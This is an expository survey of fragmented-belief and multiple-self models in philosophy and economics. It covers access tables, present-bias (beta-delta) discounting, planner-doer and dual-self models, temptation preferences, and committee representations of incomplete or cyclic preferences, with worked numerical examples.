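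Neither half of this argument is convincing. Excusing Anna from a requirement of consistency doesn't make her beliefs consistent, and a perfect memory would not make her evidence conclusive. Suppose the book contains 300 independent claims and she has credence 0.99 in each. Her credence that they are all true should then be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so she should be 95 per cent confident that the book contains a mistake. Lai observes that the same preface would be absurd in a book with only two claims. This fits the calculation, since the chance of a mistake would then be just 2 per cent. A coherent agent with one credence function can therefore write Anna's preface.

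### Which fragments hear the news?

Each fragment can update by conditionalization, but a model must also specify which fragments should change when evidence arrives. Elga and Rayo have every row update on whatever Watson works out, though they say a more general model probably would not. Egan thinks requiring every row to update is far too demanding, since only the row Watson uses to decide about the bet needs to change.

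If every fragment updated on everything, fragments would also tend to disappear. The person whose credence in rain is 0.9 at work and 0.3 at home might see four independent signs of rain, each three times as probable if it is going to rain as if it is not. If both credences update, they become 0.999 and 0.97, and hardly any disagreement is left. If only the credence at work updates, it becomes 0.999 and the one at home stays at 0.3. Egan argues that updating must often be partial, because otherwise it would be a mystery how people become fragmented.

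In one of his examples, which a friend told him as a true story, the friend is watching a film during a thunderstorm. The power fails and the television turns off, so the friend goes upstairs to check email on the computer. When the computer doesn't start, the friend feels foolish, having known all along that it needs electricity. After the power cut, the friend had updated their beliefs about the television but not those about the computer. To model the friend, we need to know what each fragment contains, which actions it guides, and which evidence can change it.

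Egan argues that believers whose perception is fallible can be better off with fragmented beliefs, even if they have the brainpower to do without fragments. For example, a driver on a hot day might see what looks like water on the road and be unable to help believing that the road is wet. With unified beliefs, the driver would conclude that it has rained, that the forecast was wrong and that the garden doesn't need watering. If the belief stays in the fragment that guides the driving, the driver slows down but keeps a well-founded opinion about the weather.

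This protection also keeps accurate perceptions from spreading. Suppose perception is right nine times in ten, and letting a belief spread gains 1 if it is true and loses 20 if it is false. On average, spreading is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the driver is better off fragmented. If a false belief loses only 5, spreading is worth +0.4 and the driver is better off unified. A driver who could treat "it looks wet" as fallible evidence, and update on that, would not need fragments, so Egan's argument applies to believers who cannot avoid the beliefs their senses give them.

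### How people might store fragments

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue that people store beliefs in separate structures, which the mind can open independently and usually updates one at a time. Several structures may contain copies of the same belief, and the more copies there are, the harder the belief is to dislodge. This would explain why people cling so tightly to the belief that they are good and clever. Elga and Rayo, by contrast, do not claim that the rows of an access table correspond to anything in the brain.

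Bendaña and Mandelbaum hypothesize that people open a new fragment when they enter a new place. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café would file it under the café and recall it more easily when reminded of the café. They also hypothesize that, to answer a question, the mind first searches the fragment for its current surroundings, then one for the topic, then one for something related, and finally its largest fragment.

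Their account also predicts when a conflict will go unrepaired. If a belief and its negation are in the same fragment, the clash is uncomfortable and automatically sets off a repair. If they are in different fragments, no repair need happen, so Lewis could have gone on contradicting himself for years. Even after a repair, the person may still be inconsistent, because they may move one of the beliefs to another fragment instead of giving it up. There it no longer causes discomfort but could still guide action.

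As evidence for fragmentation, Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Participants read messages about a warehouse fire, one of which reported oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started. The next message retracted this report. Ten minutes later, over 90 per cent of participants could recall the correction, yet 90 per cent still mentioned the paint or the gas when they answered questions about the fire, such as why it had been so intense. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the participants had stored the report and the correction in different fragments, and that questions about causes activated only the fragment containing the report. But participants with a single store of beliefs might have given the same answers if they didn't think of the correction when answering those questions.

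### Do fragments explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. On the fragmentation view, Lewis will act on his belief that the tracks run north–south when the fragment containing it is active. But an active fragment is just one that is guiding behaviour, so this amounts to saying that he will act on the belief when it is guiding his behaviour.

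A more modest claim is that people act on each of their beliefs in some circumstances, but they also sometimes act on things they don't believe. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may talk as if the tooth were gold to keep the conversation going, even though you know it isn't.

We could instead list the conditions that psychologists have found to bring a memory to mind, such as recent use or a helpful cue. Norby replies that these conditions would then provide the whole explanation. They also seem to affect individual memories. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not about spiders, even if the same memory system stores both.

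An access table risks merely listing an agent's dispositions, especially in cases like Ron's. Ron draws on different beliefs at the same moment, so his table must distinguish kinds of behaviour as well as places and times. A table with enough rows can fit any behaviour. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, answer that the rows should be fine enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them systematically.

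Their example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives in 23-H. A table with one row for recalling apartments from names and another for recalling names from apartments fits both answers. It also predicts that he could deliver a letter addressed to her but could not greet her by name through her door, so it does more than list the two answers used to build it.

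Unlike a list of cues, fragments also imply that certain beliefs will change together. If another passenger convinces Lewis that the train is heading east, he should also revise his beliefs about which side of the train faces north and where the sun will set. There would be no reason to expect this if each belief had its own cues and nothing connected them. Norby's objection is therefore strong against any theory that allows any number of fragments, but much weaker against one that specifies in advance which beliefs belong together and what brings them to mind.

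### Several pictures, one set of aims

Lewis wanted to get where he was going, whether he was on the street or on the train. Elga and Rayo's choice rule can likewise combine a single utility function with whichever credence function is active. The rows then differ only in their credences, and Lewis would have had no motive to resist a map of Princeton if someone had shown him one. His fragments are coherent but have no aims of their own. Fragmentation therefore falls between the two kinds of model, because it divides the agent's beliefs, as a several-selves model may, but leaves the agent with one set of aims, as an approximate-Bayesian model does.

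How close it is to either depends partly on how we describe memory. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two databases but being able to open only one at a time, and having one database but being able to reach only half of it. They admit they have no idea how to tell bad searching from bad organisation. An agent with limited access to a single store fits an approximate-Bayesian model.

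Elga and Rayo note that each row could also have its own value function. Egan welcomes this idea and describes someone who eats a cake while thinking only about how delicious it is, and not about their health. An access table with two value functions would fit this person's behaviour, but it would not show whether the person has one set of aims, only some of which came to mind, or two parts that want different things.

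## Is a conflict between present and future motives a bias or a contest?

Someone who eats a cake may not be thinking about their health. But people also give in to temptation when they are fully aware of how it will harm them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), describing Richard Thaler's work on self-control, refers to agents who can work out their best plan and still fail to carry it out. Dividing up such an agent's beliefs won't explain the failure, because the agent already has all the information it needs.

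Some models give the agent a single set of preferences that puts too much weight on the present. Others divide the agent into competing selves, either a present self and future selves or a patient self and an impulsive one. Much of the mathematics is the same in both kinds of model.

### A formula for present bias

Economists usually assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. For some number δ between 0 and 1, utility one period away gets a weight of δ, utility two periods away gets δ², and so on. An agent like this may be impatient, but it never reverses a plan just because time has passed, since the relative weight it gives two dates depends only on the gap between them.

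Beta-delta discounting adds a second number, β, which lowers the weight of everything that is not happening now:

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Here u_t is the agent's utility in period t, and U_t is the value the agent then places on the whole sequence. If β is below 1, the agent has present bias.

Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, and the agent can have either 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. The 15 is worth only 7.5 to it now, so it takes the 10. If the choice is between 10 in thirty days and 15 in thirty-one, the values are 5 and 7.5, so it prefers the 15. β halves both rewards while they are both in the future, so it doesn't affect which one the agent prefers. Thirty days later, the 10 is available immediately and β halves only the 15, so the agent switches to the 10.

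O'Donoghue and Rabin give an everyday example in *Doing It Now or Later*. In February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. But when 1 April comes, most people are inclined to put the work off.

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the formula in 1968 to model how much each generation cares about later ones. The conflict in their model is between different people, none of whom need be making a mistake, so the formula did not begin as a description of bias. Laibson took it from them and used it in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* as a manageable approximation to the way people and animals seem to discount, steeply over short delays and gently over long ones.

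Laibson treats a single consumer in the same way. Someone who lives for T periods becomes T players in a game, each of whom controls spending in one period. In a solution to the game, each self does what is best by its own preferences, given how the later selves will respond. Robert Strotz, who began this line of work in the 1950s, called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals". Shefrin and Thaler (1978) recount in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* that he compared them to brothers who share an estate. Each year the oldest brother divides up that year's income, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. Each brother cares about the others as well as himself.

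### Who foresees the bias?

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to them, in that order, so they give up more the longer they wait. The report's benefit comes later and is the same whenever they write it, so we can leave it out. An unbiased person writes the report in week 1.

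Now let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. A naive agent expects to have no present bias in future, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts its own behaviour. Each week, both compare the cost of writing the report now with half the cost they expect to pay later:

| Week | Cost now | Naive: expected later cost, halved | Sophisticated: expected later cost, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (in week 2), so waits | 2.5 (in week 2), so waits |
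| 2 | 5 | 4 (in week 3), so waits | 6.5 (in week 4), so writes it |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (in week 4), so waits | 6.5 (in week 4), so would wait |
| 4 | 13 | Must write it | Would have to write it |

Three weeks in a row, the naive person plans to write the report the following week, and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated person works backwards. They would wait in week 3, so putting off the report in week 2 would mean putting it off until week 4. They therefore write it in week 2. In week 1 they foresee this, so they know that waiting will delay the report by only a week.

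A single self is enough to model a naive person, who each week maximises a biased utility function based on a mistaken forecast of their later choices. A sophisticated person has to treat their own later choices like another player's moves.

Foresight helps here, but it can also backfire. Suppose the person has a single free ticket and must choose which of the four films to see. An unbiased person waits for the film worth 13. The naive person also plans to wait, but in week 3 prefers 8 now to half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees this, and so in week 2 would take 5 over half of 8. Foreseeing that too, they take 3 over half of 5 in week 1 and see the worst film. Meder, Flesch and Peeters (2017), in *Naiveté and sophistication in dynamic inconsistency*, model agents who are naive at some times and sophisticated at others, and find that self-deception can be optimal for them. The ticket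 example suggests how, since the naive person wrongly expects to be patient but sees a much better film than the sophisticated person.

Sophisticated people can even act earlier than unbiased ones. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student must write a paper over a weekend. It will be worth 12 if written on Friday night, and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday. The sport that the student would miss is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days. Subtracting this leaves 9, 10 or 5, so an unbiased student chooses Saturday. With β at 0.5, a sophisticated student would put the paper off on Saturday, because writing it then would be worth 0.5 × 18 − 8 = 1, and waiting for Sunday would be worth 0.5 × (18 − 13) = 2.5. On Friday the student is therefore choosing between Friday and Sunday. Friday is worth 0.5 × 12 − 3 = 3 and Sunday 2.5, so the student writes the paper that night. Present bias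 alone would only make someone delay an unpleasant job, but this student does it early because they expect that on Saturday they would put it off again.

A small bias can cause large losses. Suppose the cost of a job starts at 3 and rises by 10 per cent a week until a deadline in week 21, and β is 0.9. Each week, a naive person sees next week's cost as 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of this week's, and waits. They end up doing the job at the deadline, at a cost of about 20, while a sophisticated person does it in week 1 at a cost of 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a small bias can cause heavy losses only for naive people when costs are immediate, and only for sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

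They measure these losses from an imaginary week 0, when no choice is pressing and every week counts equally. By that measure, the sophisticated person who writes the report in week 2 instead of week 1 loses 2. But the self in charge in week 1 prefers the delay, because it values the later cost at 2.5 and the immediate one at 3. If the delay results from a bias, that self's preference is part of the problem, but if the selves are players with equal standing, forcing the week-1 self to write the report makes it worse off.

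A sophisticated agent can also use one bias to counter another. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) gives the example of a yoga class that takes 10 units of effort and brings a later benefit of 19. A basic membership costs 1 now and 2 at the class, while a deluxe membership costs 4 now and nothing later. Suppose the agent gives double weight to any payment or effort that is immediate. A naive agent buys the basic membership, because it expects a total burden of 2 × 1 + 2 + 10 = 14, which is less than 19. On the day, the fee and effort feel like 24, so it stays at home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would skip the class with either membership, and buys neither. Now suppose the sophisticated agent also hates waste, so that skipping the class feels like losing half of what it has already paid. With a deluxe membership, going would feel like a loss of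 1 and skipping like a loss of 2, so it would go. It therefore buys the deluxe membership, although an unbiased agent would do better with the basic one.

### A planner and a series of doers

Changing one's mind is not always a failure of self-control. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner but at dinner time will want meat. It is not obvious which he should buy. They compare him with someone who knows that hunger and the smell from the kitchen always lead them to order too much in restaurants. This person would be sensible to phone in the order at three. The two cases differ because the second person regards the earlier preference as the right one.

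Shefrin and Thaler argue that Strotz's agent has different preferences at different times, but that nothing in his model makes the earlier ones better, and there is no conflict at any single moment. They therefore model a person as one planner, who is present throughout, and a series of doers, one for each period. The doer in period t controls the person's consumption in that period, cₜ, and cares only about the immediate satisfaction Zₜ(cₜ). The planner cares about all the doers and has the utility function V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T).

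Suppose there are three periods, £30 to spend, and satisfaction equal to the square root of spending. If the planner adds up the three satisfactions, the best plan is to spend £10 in each period, for a total of about 9.5. But the first doer would spend all £30, for a total of about 5.5. The planner is like an employer whose staff have different aims, and Shefrin and Thaler expect people to control themselves in the ways that firms control employees. They explain the once-popular Christmas savings clubs this way, since for many years the clubs paid no interest but kept the money out of reach.

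### When two selves reduce to one

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, develop a similar idea for decisions of all kinds. A patient long-run self plays against a sequence of short-run selves, each of which exists for one period. They agree about how good the present outcome is, but the short-run selves ignore the future. Each period has two steps:

1. The long-run self chooses how much self-control to exert. This changes what the short-run self wants, at some cost in utility.
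2. The short-run self chooses the act it now likes best.

The long-run self can't settle all this in advance, and must decide afresh each period. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game is equivalent to a decision by one agent under four conditions:

- any use of self-control has a cost;
- enough self-control can bring about any available act;
- utility varies continuously with the act and the amount of self-control;
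- when the short-run self is indifferent, the long-run self can tip the balance at negligible cost.

Let u(a) be the present utility of an act without self-control, and let C(a) be the lowest cost at which the long-run self can get the short-run self to choose it. Both may depend on the circumstances, such as how much money the agent has. The single agent then maximises

Σ δ^(t−1) [u(aₜ) − C(aₜ)]

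or the expected value of this sum if the future is uncertain. The reason is fairly simple. A short-run self acts once and doesn't care what happens next, so it has no reason to threaten, bargain or plan. For any act the long-run self wants, it can work out the cheapest way to bring that act about. Only one player has a strategic choice to make, and we can replace the other with a price list.

The reduced model gives a different answer to the report problem. Suppose δ is 1 and self-control reduces utility by γ times the present utility that the short-run self gives up. Writing the report in week 1 then reduces utility by 3(1 + γ), because the short-run self has to resist seeing the film. Waiting until week 4 reduces it by 13, since by then there is no alternative to resist. The agent writes the report in week 1 if γ is below 10/3 and in week 4 if γ is higher. Weeks 2 and 3 are never best,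 whereas a sophisticated agent with β = 0.5 chooses week 2.

The difference comes from how each model treats future effort. If γ is 1, writing the report costs the long-run self 6 in week 1 and 10 in week 2, so it does not wait. But suppose it ignored the self-control it would need later. In week 3 it would compare 16 with 13, and wait. In week 2 it would therefore compare 10 with 13, and write the report. In week 1 it would therefore compare 6 with 5, and wait. These figures are twice those in the table for the sophisticated person. Fudenberg and Levine credit Ted O'Donoghue and George Loewenstein with the general point that if each long-run self ignores the future costs of self-control, the model turns back into a game between successive selves and gives the same results as beta-delta discounting.

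The two models also agree when the agent won't need any self-control later. Fudenberg and Levine imagine someone who visits a bank before each night out. There is nothing to buy in the bank, so the short-run self does not mind how much cash they take, and the long-run self can ration it for free. With logarithmic utility, a person who always had all their wealth to hand would save a share of

δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

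in each period. If δ is 0.9 and γ is 1, that is 82 per cent. With the bank they save 90 per cent, just as they would if self-control were free. Now suppose they unexpectedly receive some cash during the evening. They will choose how much to spend by maximising (1 + γ)u(now) + δV(later), where V is the value of the money they keep. Dividing by 1 + γ gives the beta-delta formula, with β = 1/(1 + γ), or 0.5 in this case.

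This set-up also explains Matthew Rabin's puzzle about risk. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. If someone judged all gambles by their effect on total wealth, and refused this one at every level of wealth below $350,000, then at $340,000 they would also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Hardly anyone would do that. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a person on a night out with $300 measures the small gamble against their pocket money. When γ is at least 0.35, they would spend the whole $105 if they won. With logarithmic utility they refuse, because 200 × 405 = 81,000 is less than 300² = 90,000. They measure the large gamble against their wealth, and accept it.

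If the short-run self cares only about the current period, the model's predictions depend too heavily on the exact timing of decisions, and even on whether the modeller adds periods in which nothing happens. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) later set out to fix this in *Timing and Self-Control*. The problem disappears if the short-run self looks ahead a little.

### One agent who suffers from temptation

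*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models the agent as a single self from the start. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger. They also prefer a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish to one that serves both, because the hamburger will tempt them at lunchtime. In standard decision theory, by contrast, an extra option never does harm, because the agent can ignore it.

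The agent has two utility functions. The first, u, gives the value of an option when there are no others to tempt the agent, and the second, v, measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y both taken from A

Suppose the values are as follows:

| | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Hamburger | 2 | 4 | 6 |

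When both are on the menu, the agent chooses the vegetarian dish because it has the higher total. The menu is worth 3, which is that total of 7 minus the hamburger's temptation of 4. The dish alone would be worth 6, so having to resist the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3. If the hamburger's temptation were 6 instead of 4, the agent would eat it, and the menu would be worth 2, the same as a menu with only hamburgers.

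Gul and Pesendorfer prove that preferences over menus fit this formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Three are standard: a complete and transitive ranking, continuity and independence. The fourth, set betweenness, is that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. An agent that satisfies these axioms ranks menus consistently, and its preferences do not change between morning and lunchtime.

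Fudenberg and Levine's model takes the same form when the cost of self-control is proportional to the pleasure forgone. Write p(x) for the immediate pleasure of an option and w(x) for its later value. The value of a menu to the long-run self is then

max [p(x) + w(x) − γ(max p(y) − p(x))] = max [(1 + γ)p(x) + w(x)] − γ max p(y)

This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula with u = p + w and v = γp. The game between two selves can therefore be modelled as a single agent who may prefer smaller menus.

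The match fails if each extra bit of self-control costs more than the last. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with an example from the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini, in which an agent chooses among broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream. In a version with simpler numbers, the foods have long-run values of 10, 8 and 0, and temptations of 0, 1 and 3. The cost of self-control is the square of the difference in temptation between the most tempting food on the menu and the one chosen. Without ice cream on the menu, broccoli is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and yogurt 8, so the agent eats broccoli. With ice cream, broccoli is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and yogurt 8 − 4 = 4, so the agent switches to yogurt, even though it doesn't choose the ice cream. This couldn't happen if costs were proportional to temptation, because adding ice cream would raise the cost of choosing broccoli and yogurt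 by the same amount.

Fudenberg and Levine prefer rising costs because self-control seems to be a limited resource. They cite an experiment in which people chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad while remembering a number. Among those remembering seven digits, 63 per cent chose cake, compared with 41 per cent of those remembering two. But rising costs don't require a second self either. In *Uphill self-control*, Noor and Takeoka (2010) represent such costs with a single ranking of menus that satisfies all of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms except independence.

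Gul and Pesendorfer show that if self-control is impossibly hard, their agent always picks the most tempting option and so behaves just like Strotz's succession of selves. The two models still differ on what is good for the agent. When a restaurant takes the hamburger off the menu, Gul and Pesendorfer's agent is better off. On Strotz's model, the morning self gains but the lunchtime self loses, so the change is not a clear improvement, because not every self prefers it. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2002) extends the comparison to beta-delta discounting. In finite settings, its model can produce all the behaviour that changing preferences produce, and it also allows the agent to resist temptation.

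### Bargaining by precedent

In all these models, resisting temptation requires either a loss of utility or some arrangement that removes the temptation. The psychologist George Ainslie argues in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that people can resist while paying full attention to what tempts them, simply because their present prospects favour resisting. He holds that a person has competing interests, such as an interest in drinking tonight and an interest in feeling well tomorrow. No interest can permanently eliminate the others, so the result resembles a bargain in which today's choice sets a precedent for later ones.

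Suppose someone chooses every week between 10 units of utility at once and 15 the next day, again with β at 0.5 and δ at 1. If they consider only today's choice, they prefer the 10, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to them now. But suppose they expect to make the same choice in each of the next two weeks as they make today. Giving in is then worth 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, and holding out is worth 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 22.5, so they hold out without using willpower or changing how they discount.

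The bargain lasts only as long as the expectation does. Someone who is sure that they will give in next week whatever they do now gains nothing by holding out, so they take the 10. Two people with the same rewards and the same discounting can therefore settle into opposite habits. Ainslie accepts that this theory no longer predicts a unique outcome from what we know of a person's incentives, whereas Fudenberg and Levine count unique predictions as a main advantage of their own theory. The bargain also fails if the person knows which week will be the last. They will give in that week, which removes the reason to hold out the week before, and so on back to the present.

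Ainslie thinks this kind of self-control is hard to explain with beta-delta discounting, and prefers a pure hyperbolic curve, on which the value of a reward after a delay D is proportional to 1/(1 + kD). The beta-delta formula is enough for this small example, though.

### Five ways to divide an agent

Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, sorts the economic models into five types by how they determine which self gets its way.

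| What settles it | What the model assumes | Single-agent equivalent reported |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of decision | A planner sets rules in advance, and a short-sighted doer chooses within them | Yes |
| Costly influence | The deliberate self pays to change what the impulsive self wants or knows, and the impulsive self then acts | Yes |
| Costly override | The deliberate self acts, and pays for departing from what the impulsive self would have done | Yes |
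| A game with private information | Each self knows things that the other does not | No |
| Chance | Circumstances, character and past choices make one self or the other more likely to take over | No |

The planner-doer model belongs to the first type. Embrey's main criticism of that type is that the agent's disposition has to change from one decision to the next for no reason given in the model. Fudenberg and Levine's model belongs to the second type.

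Models of the fourth type mostly explain errors of judgement. In one, an intuitive system forms an impression and a deliberate system acts on it without access to the underlying evidence. The two systems have the same aims, so they are more like fragments than selves.

The fifth type can describe people who act without considering the future, whereas beta-delta discounting would have to describe them as considering it but giving it little weight. The best-known example is a model of addiction by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. In their model, a "cold" self chooses how to live, knowing that some situations are more likely to set off a craving. During a craving, a "hot" self takes the drug whatever the consequences.

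### Should we take the selves literally?

Shefrin and Thaler's paper and Fudenberg and Levine's both open with Donald McIntosh's remark that self-control is paradoxical unless the mind contains more than one source of energy, each partly independent of the others. If someone holds themselves back, one part of them must be restraining another. Fudenberg and Levine add that brain scans link impulsive and planned behaviour to different areas.

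The student who writes a paper on Friday night gives us another reason to see the conflict as a contest. An observer who knew only that the student had a bias towards the present would expect them to put the paper off. We can explain the hurry only by supposing that the student expects to want something else on Saturday and writes the paper before that can interfere, much as they might work around an unreliable colleague.

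Embrey argues that modelling separate selves matters even when a single-agent model makes the same predictions, because the two models suggest different causes. On the usual reading of beta-delta discounting, a low β is part of someone's tastes, and people who save too little are impatient. If the extra weight on the present instead comes from the effort of resisting temptation, they may save too little because dull work and constant scrimping have exhausted their willpower. Relieving those pressures might help them save. But this argument supports modelling the cost of self-control, which Noor and Takeoka do with a single agent.

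Fudenberg and Levine find the language of two selves suggestive, but write that their model could equally describe a single self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems. Their short-run self has little character of its own, since it has no aim that the long-run self does not share and never has to consider what anyone else will do.

Successive selves look more like real players, since each must predict what the next will do. But their number depends on the length of the period. Someone who makes the same choices all year has 52 selves if the modeller works in weeks and 365 if the modeller works in days. The selves also share the same β, δ and tastes, and differ only in which moment they count as the present. We could equally describe the sophisticated person as a single agent who gives extra weight to the present, knows it, and plans around it. This description keeps the strategic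 reasoning that the Friday student needs without adding other players.

Bernheim and Rangel reject the dual-self reading of their own model. They deny that what addicts do in a craving reflects any underlying preference, because addicts often regard it as a mistake at the time. Embrey objects that this conflicts with the principle that choices reveal preferences, and that preferences can vary with the situation. But in a craving, the hot self takes the drug whatever it costs and whatever else is on offer. It never weighs alternatives, so its choices reveal very little about what it wants, and it is doubtful that it wants anything.

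## Can inconsistent preferences be represented by a committee?

In the models so far, selves take turns or one manages the other. They could also decide together, like a committee. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that prefers pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms to pizza with either one alone, and either one to plain cheese. Offered a swap between pepperoni and mushrooms, it keeps whichever it already has.

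Wentworth compares the agent to a committee of two in which each member has a veto. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. Neither objects to adding a topping, but each vetoes any swap that removes the one they want. This refusal to swap differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap in either direction as long as it cost nothing.

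A single utility function could match all the agent's preferences, for example by assigning 0 to cheese, 1 to pepperoni, 2 to mushrooms and 3 to both toppings. But this function would wrongly predict that the agent will trade pepperoni for mushrooms.

### How many members does it take?

A veto committee prefers X to Y if at least one member ranks X higher and no member ranks it lower. The order dimension of an agent's preferences is the smallest number of members a veto committee needs to have exactly those preferences. The pizza agent's preferences have an order dimension of two.

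With finitely many options, some veto committee will match any transitive preferences that contain no cycle. The committee has one member for each complete ranking of the options that agrees with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers X to Y, so does every member. If the agent has no preference between them, some members rank X above Y and others rank Y above X, so at least one member vetoes a swap in either direction. Both kinds of ranking exist because either order can be added to the agent's preferences without creating a cycle. Adding "X over Y" would create one only if the existing preferences already led from Y to X, and then, by transitivity, the agent would already prefer Y to X.

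This method usually appoints far more members than necessary, but two are not always enough. Suppose the menu also has olives, and the agent accepts extra toppings but never gives one up. It won't swap olives for mushrooms and pepperoni, so some member must rank olives alone higher. Some member must also rank mushrooms alone above olives and pepperoni. No single member can do both, because that member's ranking would be

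olives > mushrooms and pepperoni ≥ mushrooms > olives and pepperoni ≥ olives

Pepperoni needs a separate member for the same reason, so the order dimension is three.

A committee may need infinitely many members if there are infinitely many options, but sometimes a finite one is enough. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) gives an example equivalent to someone who prefers longer concerts to shorter ones and live concerts to recordings, but has no preference between a live concert and a longer recording. Two members can represent these preferences, one for length and one for live music. However, the member for length is indifferent between a live concert and a recording of the same length, although the agent prefers the live one. If every member had to share all the agent's strict preferences, no finite committee would work.

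The method also relies on transitivity. Wentworth ensures this by counting any chain of preferences from one option to another as a preference. But Bradley argues that rationality does not require incomplete preferences to be transitive. Someone could prefer A to B and B to C, have no preference between A and C, and still be Suzumura consistent. No veto committee has exactly these preferences, because a committee that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

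### Committees that compare lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern themselves doubted whether completeness was a reasonable idealisation, as *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) points out. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out what remains of expected utility theory without it. They kept transitivity and independence, and made continuity slightly stronger. Preferences over lotteries satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

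p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Here E_p[u] is the expected utility of lottery p according to u. This is called a multi-utility representation, and it works like a veto committee whose members maximise expected utility. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) answers a question that Dubra and his colleagues left open about lotteries with finitely many prizes. It shows that the result holds if the set of possible outcomes is finite or countably infinite, but can fail if the set is larger.

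A function in U need not belong to a self. Leonetti mentions decision makers who really are made up of several agents, but also a person who can't compare two lotteries because they are unsure of their own future tastes. The preferences also don't determine how many members the committee has. Adding a member whose utilities are the average of two existing members' utilities would never change a decision, because the new member would object only when at least one of those two did.

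### Cycles need a different voting rule

The agents discussed so far have incomplete preferences but no conflicting ones, so they are not inconsistent. A veto committee cannot represent cyclic preferences. If it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, every member's utilities would have to satisfy u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(A). Every member would then be indifferent between the three options, so the committee would have no preferences among them.

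A majority can produce a cycle. Recall the professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and C to A. We can model her as three members, each of whom wants a certain minimum salary and otherwise cares only about rank:

| Member's minimum salary | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
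| $5,000 | A | B | C |
| $5,500 | B | C | A |
| $6,000 | C | A | B |

Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. Each member has a consistent ranking, yet the dean can still move the committee from A to C to B and back to A, collecting $20 at each vote.

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of preferences between pairs of options. A preference for X over Y takes two committee members. The first ranks X first, Y second and the remaining options after them in some order. The second ranks those remaining options in the reverse order, then X, then Y. They agree that X is better than Y and cancel each other out on every other pair. Repeating this for each preference gives the whole pattern. Ten options form 45 pairs, so 90 members are enough.

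A majority committee can therefore fit any agent's choices between pairs, so finding one that fits is no evidence that the agent contains several selves. The professor's three members at least share a recognisable aim, whereas the rankings of McGarvey's members are chosen only to make the majority votes match the agent's choices.

Leonetti also proves a more general result for lotteries, which covers both voting rules. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy independence, and every lottery is at least as good as itself, but the preferences may not be transitive, complete or continuous. Then there are groups of utility functions such that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when every group contains at least one function that gives p at least as much expected utility as q. Each function represents a committee member. If each group has one member, every member has a veto. If there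 are three members and the groups are the three possible pairs, p needs the support of at least two members, which is majority rule.

Committees whose members maximise expected utility can explain the professor's preferences but not those of Allais's subjects, which violate independence. Many people favour the $2,400 prize in the first of Allais's choices and the $2,500 prize in the second. No member can have both preferences, so each member votes for the same prize in both choices. Under any fixed voting rule, the committee therefore chooses the same prize both times.

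Wentworth has another way to deal with apparent reversals. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we treat "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" as different options, the preferences no longer conflict and a veto committee can represent them. Wentworth's main example is a market, where different distributions of wealth can underlie the same prices.

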